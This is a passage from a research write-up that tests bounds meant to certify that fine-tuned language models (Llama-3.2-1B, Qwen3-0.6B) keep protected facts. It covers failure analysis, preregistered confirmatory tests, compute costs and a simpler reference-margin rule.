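The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. About 62% of the facts certified by the simplified bound had R ≥ a, so if failures were unrelated to R, some should have appeared among the other 38%. The 34 failures are not independent, because nine came from one condition and six from another. Even if each of the 14 conditions counts only once, all the failures would have R ≥ a by chance about 0.1% of the time.

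However, R did not predict failure reliably. Most facts with R ≥ a survived every test run. The share that the model forgot at least once rose with R/a, reaching 63% when R was at least 16 times a. R is computed as if the noise were as large as possible at every step and always pointed in the worst direction, so it can greatly overstate the risk of forgetting.

The simplified bound uses the final coefficients at earlier checks, which could explain the failures. Su and Zhang tested this with the per-time bound, which uses the correct coefficients for each check, adds up the resulting probabilities, and needs no R. It still failed on 14 facts, all with R ≥ a, so the first-order model itself must have been wrong for these facts.

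The spread of the final margins across test runs supports this. Among the facts on which the simplified bound failed, the median standard deviation was 14.6 times the model's prediction. It was 2.7 times the prediction for all facts with R ≥ a, and 1.6 times for facts with R < a. Noise outside the eight measured directions may explain part of the excess. Multiplying the variance estimate by a constant doesn't fix the problem, since even a factor of 128 left two failures in the earlier conditions.

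Doubling the variance covers a standard deviation up to √2 ≈ 1.41 times the prediction, but the actual standard deviation was larger than that for 59% of the facts with R < a. The variance assumption behind the Freedman bound therefore appears to be false for most of the facts that the complete bound could certify. The bound still held because the facts it certified were far from the boundary, with a − R more than three times the actual standard deviation for 99% of them.

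The success of the complete bound is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind it. R seems mainly to indicate when the response to noise is changing too much for the model to be reliable. The last row of the table supports this, because accepting every fact with R < a, without using the variance, also produced no forgetting.

### A failed screen and two confirmatory tests

Su and Zhang first tried to repair the simplified bound with a screen. For each certified fact, they computed a/√V, the distance to the boundary relative to the estimated noise. If the median for a condition was at least 30, they used the simplified Freedman bound for all facts in that condition. Otherwise, they used the Azuma bound.

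The screen did not fail in any of the 41 earlier conditions in their main analysis, and it certified 64% of eligible facts. They then fixed its threshold and tested it on new starting states, where it failed in 5 of the 31 usable conditions of the main study, one more than the preregistered criterion allowed. In one Qwen3-0.6B condition, the median was 45, well above the threshold, yet the simplified bound failed on 9 of the 31 facts it certified. The median for a whole condition can be high even when the first-order model fails for a few of its facts.

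Su and Zhang added the rule based on R later, after they looked at the results of 15 new conditions and noticed that failures occurred only where R ≥ a. They then preregistered a test on the conditions whose test runs had not yet started, followed by a second study with new seeds.

| Evidence | Conditions | Facts on which the simplified bound failed | Of these, with R ≥ a | Failed conditions, complete bound |
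|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 112 | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| First confirmatory test | 19 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second confirmatory study | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The confirmatory tests provide little evidence about where failures occur. At the overall rate of 62%, three out of three facts would have R ≥ a by chance about a quarter of the time. The second study required at least five failed facts to reach a decision, so its result on this point was officially undecided. Its one failure came from a single forgetting event, on a fact whose bound was so small that one event was significant.

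The evidence that the complete bound holds is stronger, but the preregistered criterion was easy to meet. It allowed up to three failed conditions in each test. The simplified bound failed in two conditions in the first test and one in the second, so it would also have met the criterion. In the second study, 13 of the 24 conditions had no forgetting events among eligible facts, so neither bound could have failed in those conditions. The complete bound certified only 15% of eligible facts in the first test and 17% in the second.

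Individual tests also had little power. A fact with a bound of 0.05 counted as a failure only if the model forgot it in at least 8 of 32 runs. The test would detect a violation 80% of the time only if the true probability of forgetting were about 0.30. The pooled result of zero forgetting events in 34,256 fact-runs is much better evidence that forgetting is rare among certified facts, but those fact-runs share starting weights and batches, so they are far from independent.

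With the same model and learning rate, the number of forgetting events also varied greatly between seeds, from 0 to 210 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0 to 233 in Qwen3-0.6B. When Su and Zhang rebuilt one condition with the same code, data and type of hardware, the average starting margin was 0.658 instead of 0.608, and the outcome changed. A bound computed for one starting state therefore shouldn't be reused for another, even if the settings are identical.

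### Applying the bounds to real training

The mathematical guarantee covers only the surrogate. Extending it to the model would require knowing that the actual margin stays within some distance γ of the surrogate, except with a known probability. The bound could then use a − R − γ instead of a − R and add that probability. Su and Zhang have no such limit on the distance between the margin and the surrogate. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, which is the kind of result needed, but notes that fine-tuning does not always behave linearly.

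The experiments also used SGD for the new task, while many developers use Adam. With Adam, the effect of a nudge stayed proportional to its size for only about ten steps. After that, a response coefficient measured with one size of nudge no longer applies to nudges of another size.

Other work has had similar trouble differentiating through training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that derivatives through standard training routines were often infinite or useless, and proposes changes that make the routines smoother. Ilyas and Engstrom say their method can handle several optimisers, including Adam, sometimes after small changes to the training routine. Similar changes might make response coefficients usable with Adam, but the developer would then have to fine-tune with the modified routine.

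Another problem is the amount of compute that probing requires. For a 40-step run, probing eight directions both ways from steps 0, 10, 20 and 30 takes 16 × (40 + 30 + 20 + 10) = 1,600 training steps, or 40 full runs. Su and Zhang report a similar median, equivalent to 38 test runs. The number of steps grows with the square of the run's length, and at 80 steps the median was equivalent to 68 test runs.

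The alternative is simulation, which means repeating the planned fine-tuning to check which facts survive. If a fact survives 59 independent runs, its probability of being forgotten is below 0.05 with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. Simulation takes more compute than probing at 40 steps and less at 80. It tests the actual model, works with any optimiser and covers all the protected facts in the same runs. It could also certify many of the facts that survive despite having R ≥ a.

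Probing has an advantage when the acceptable risk is very small. Certifying a probability of 0.001 by simulation would take about 3,000 surviving runs, while the bound can produce such a value without extra computation. But the value is only as reliable as the surrogate, and 32 test runs are too few to check it. If the developer plans to train only once, it is simpler to train the model, test the protected facts and start again if too many have been forgotten. Su and Zhang suggest that a probability is useful mainly when a developer repeats the same update many times, such as when adapting a shared model for many users.

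Exact differentiation could replace the probes in some cases. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes metagradients, which are derivatives taken through an entire training run. The calculation works backwards to find how a final output depends on the weights at each earlier step, so it would give the final response coefficients in every direction instead of just eight. Ilyas and Engstrom say that, in practice, each output takes three to five times as much compute as training. For 64 final margins, that would be equivalent to 192 to 320 training runs, so this method would use less compute than probing only if there were about ten facts or fewer. R would require further calculations for the earlier checks.

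### The reference margin as a simpler score

In five of the six conditions in which Su and Zhang compared rankings, the distance a ranked facts by their risk of being forgotten better than the simplified Freedman bound did. Computing a requires only the reference run, instead of about 38 runs, and no gradients.

This fits the earlier evidence that weakly held answers are the easiest to lose. The heuristic analysis in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* also accounts for noise, dividing the gap between margin and average interference by the size of the noise. If facts differ much more in margin than in interference or noise, the margin alone will rank them well. The reference margin also includes interference from the reference run, which a margin measured before training would not include.

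Su and Zhang also tested a simpler rule, which certifies a fact if its reference margin a is at least 0.66, the lowest threshold that passed on every earlier condition. On the 71 newer conditions, the rule had no failures and certified 12% of eligible facts, compared with 19% for the complete bound. Across all conditions, the models forgot facts certified by the margin rule five times in about 18,000 fact-runs.

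The complete bound therefore certified more facts without a fitted margin threshold, and the models forgot none of them. But R < a is easier to satisfy when a is large, so part of the bound's success must come from the margin. As with inner products, a fairer test of R would compare facts with nearly equal margins.
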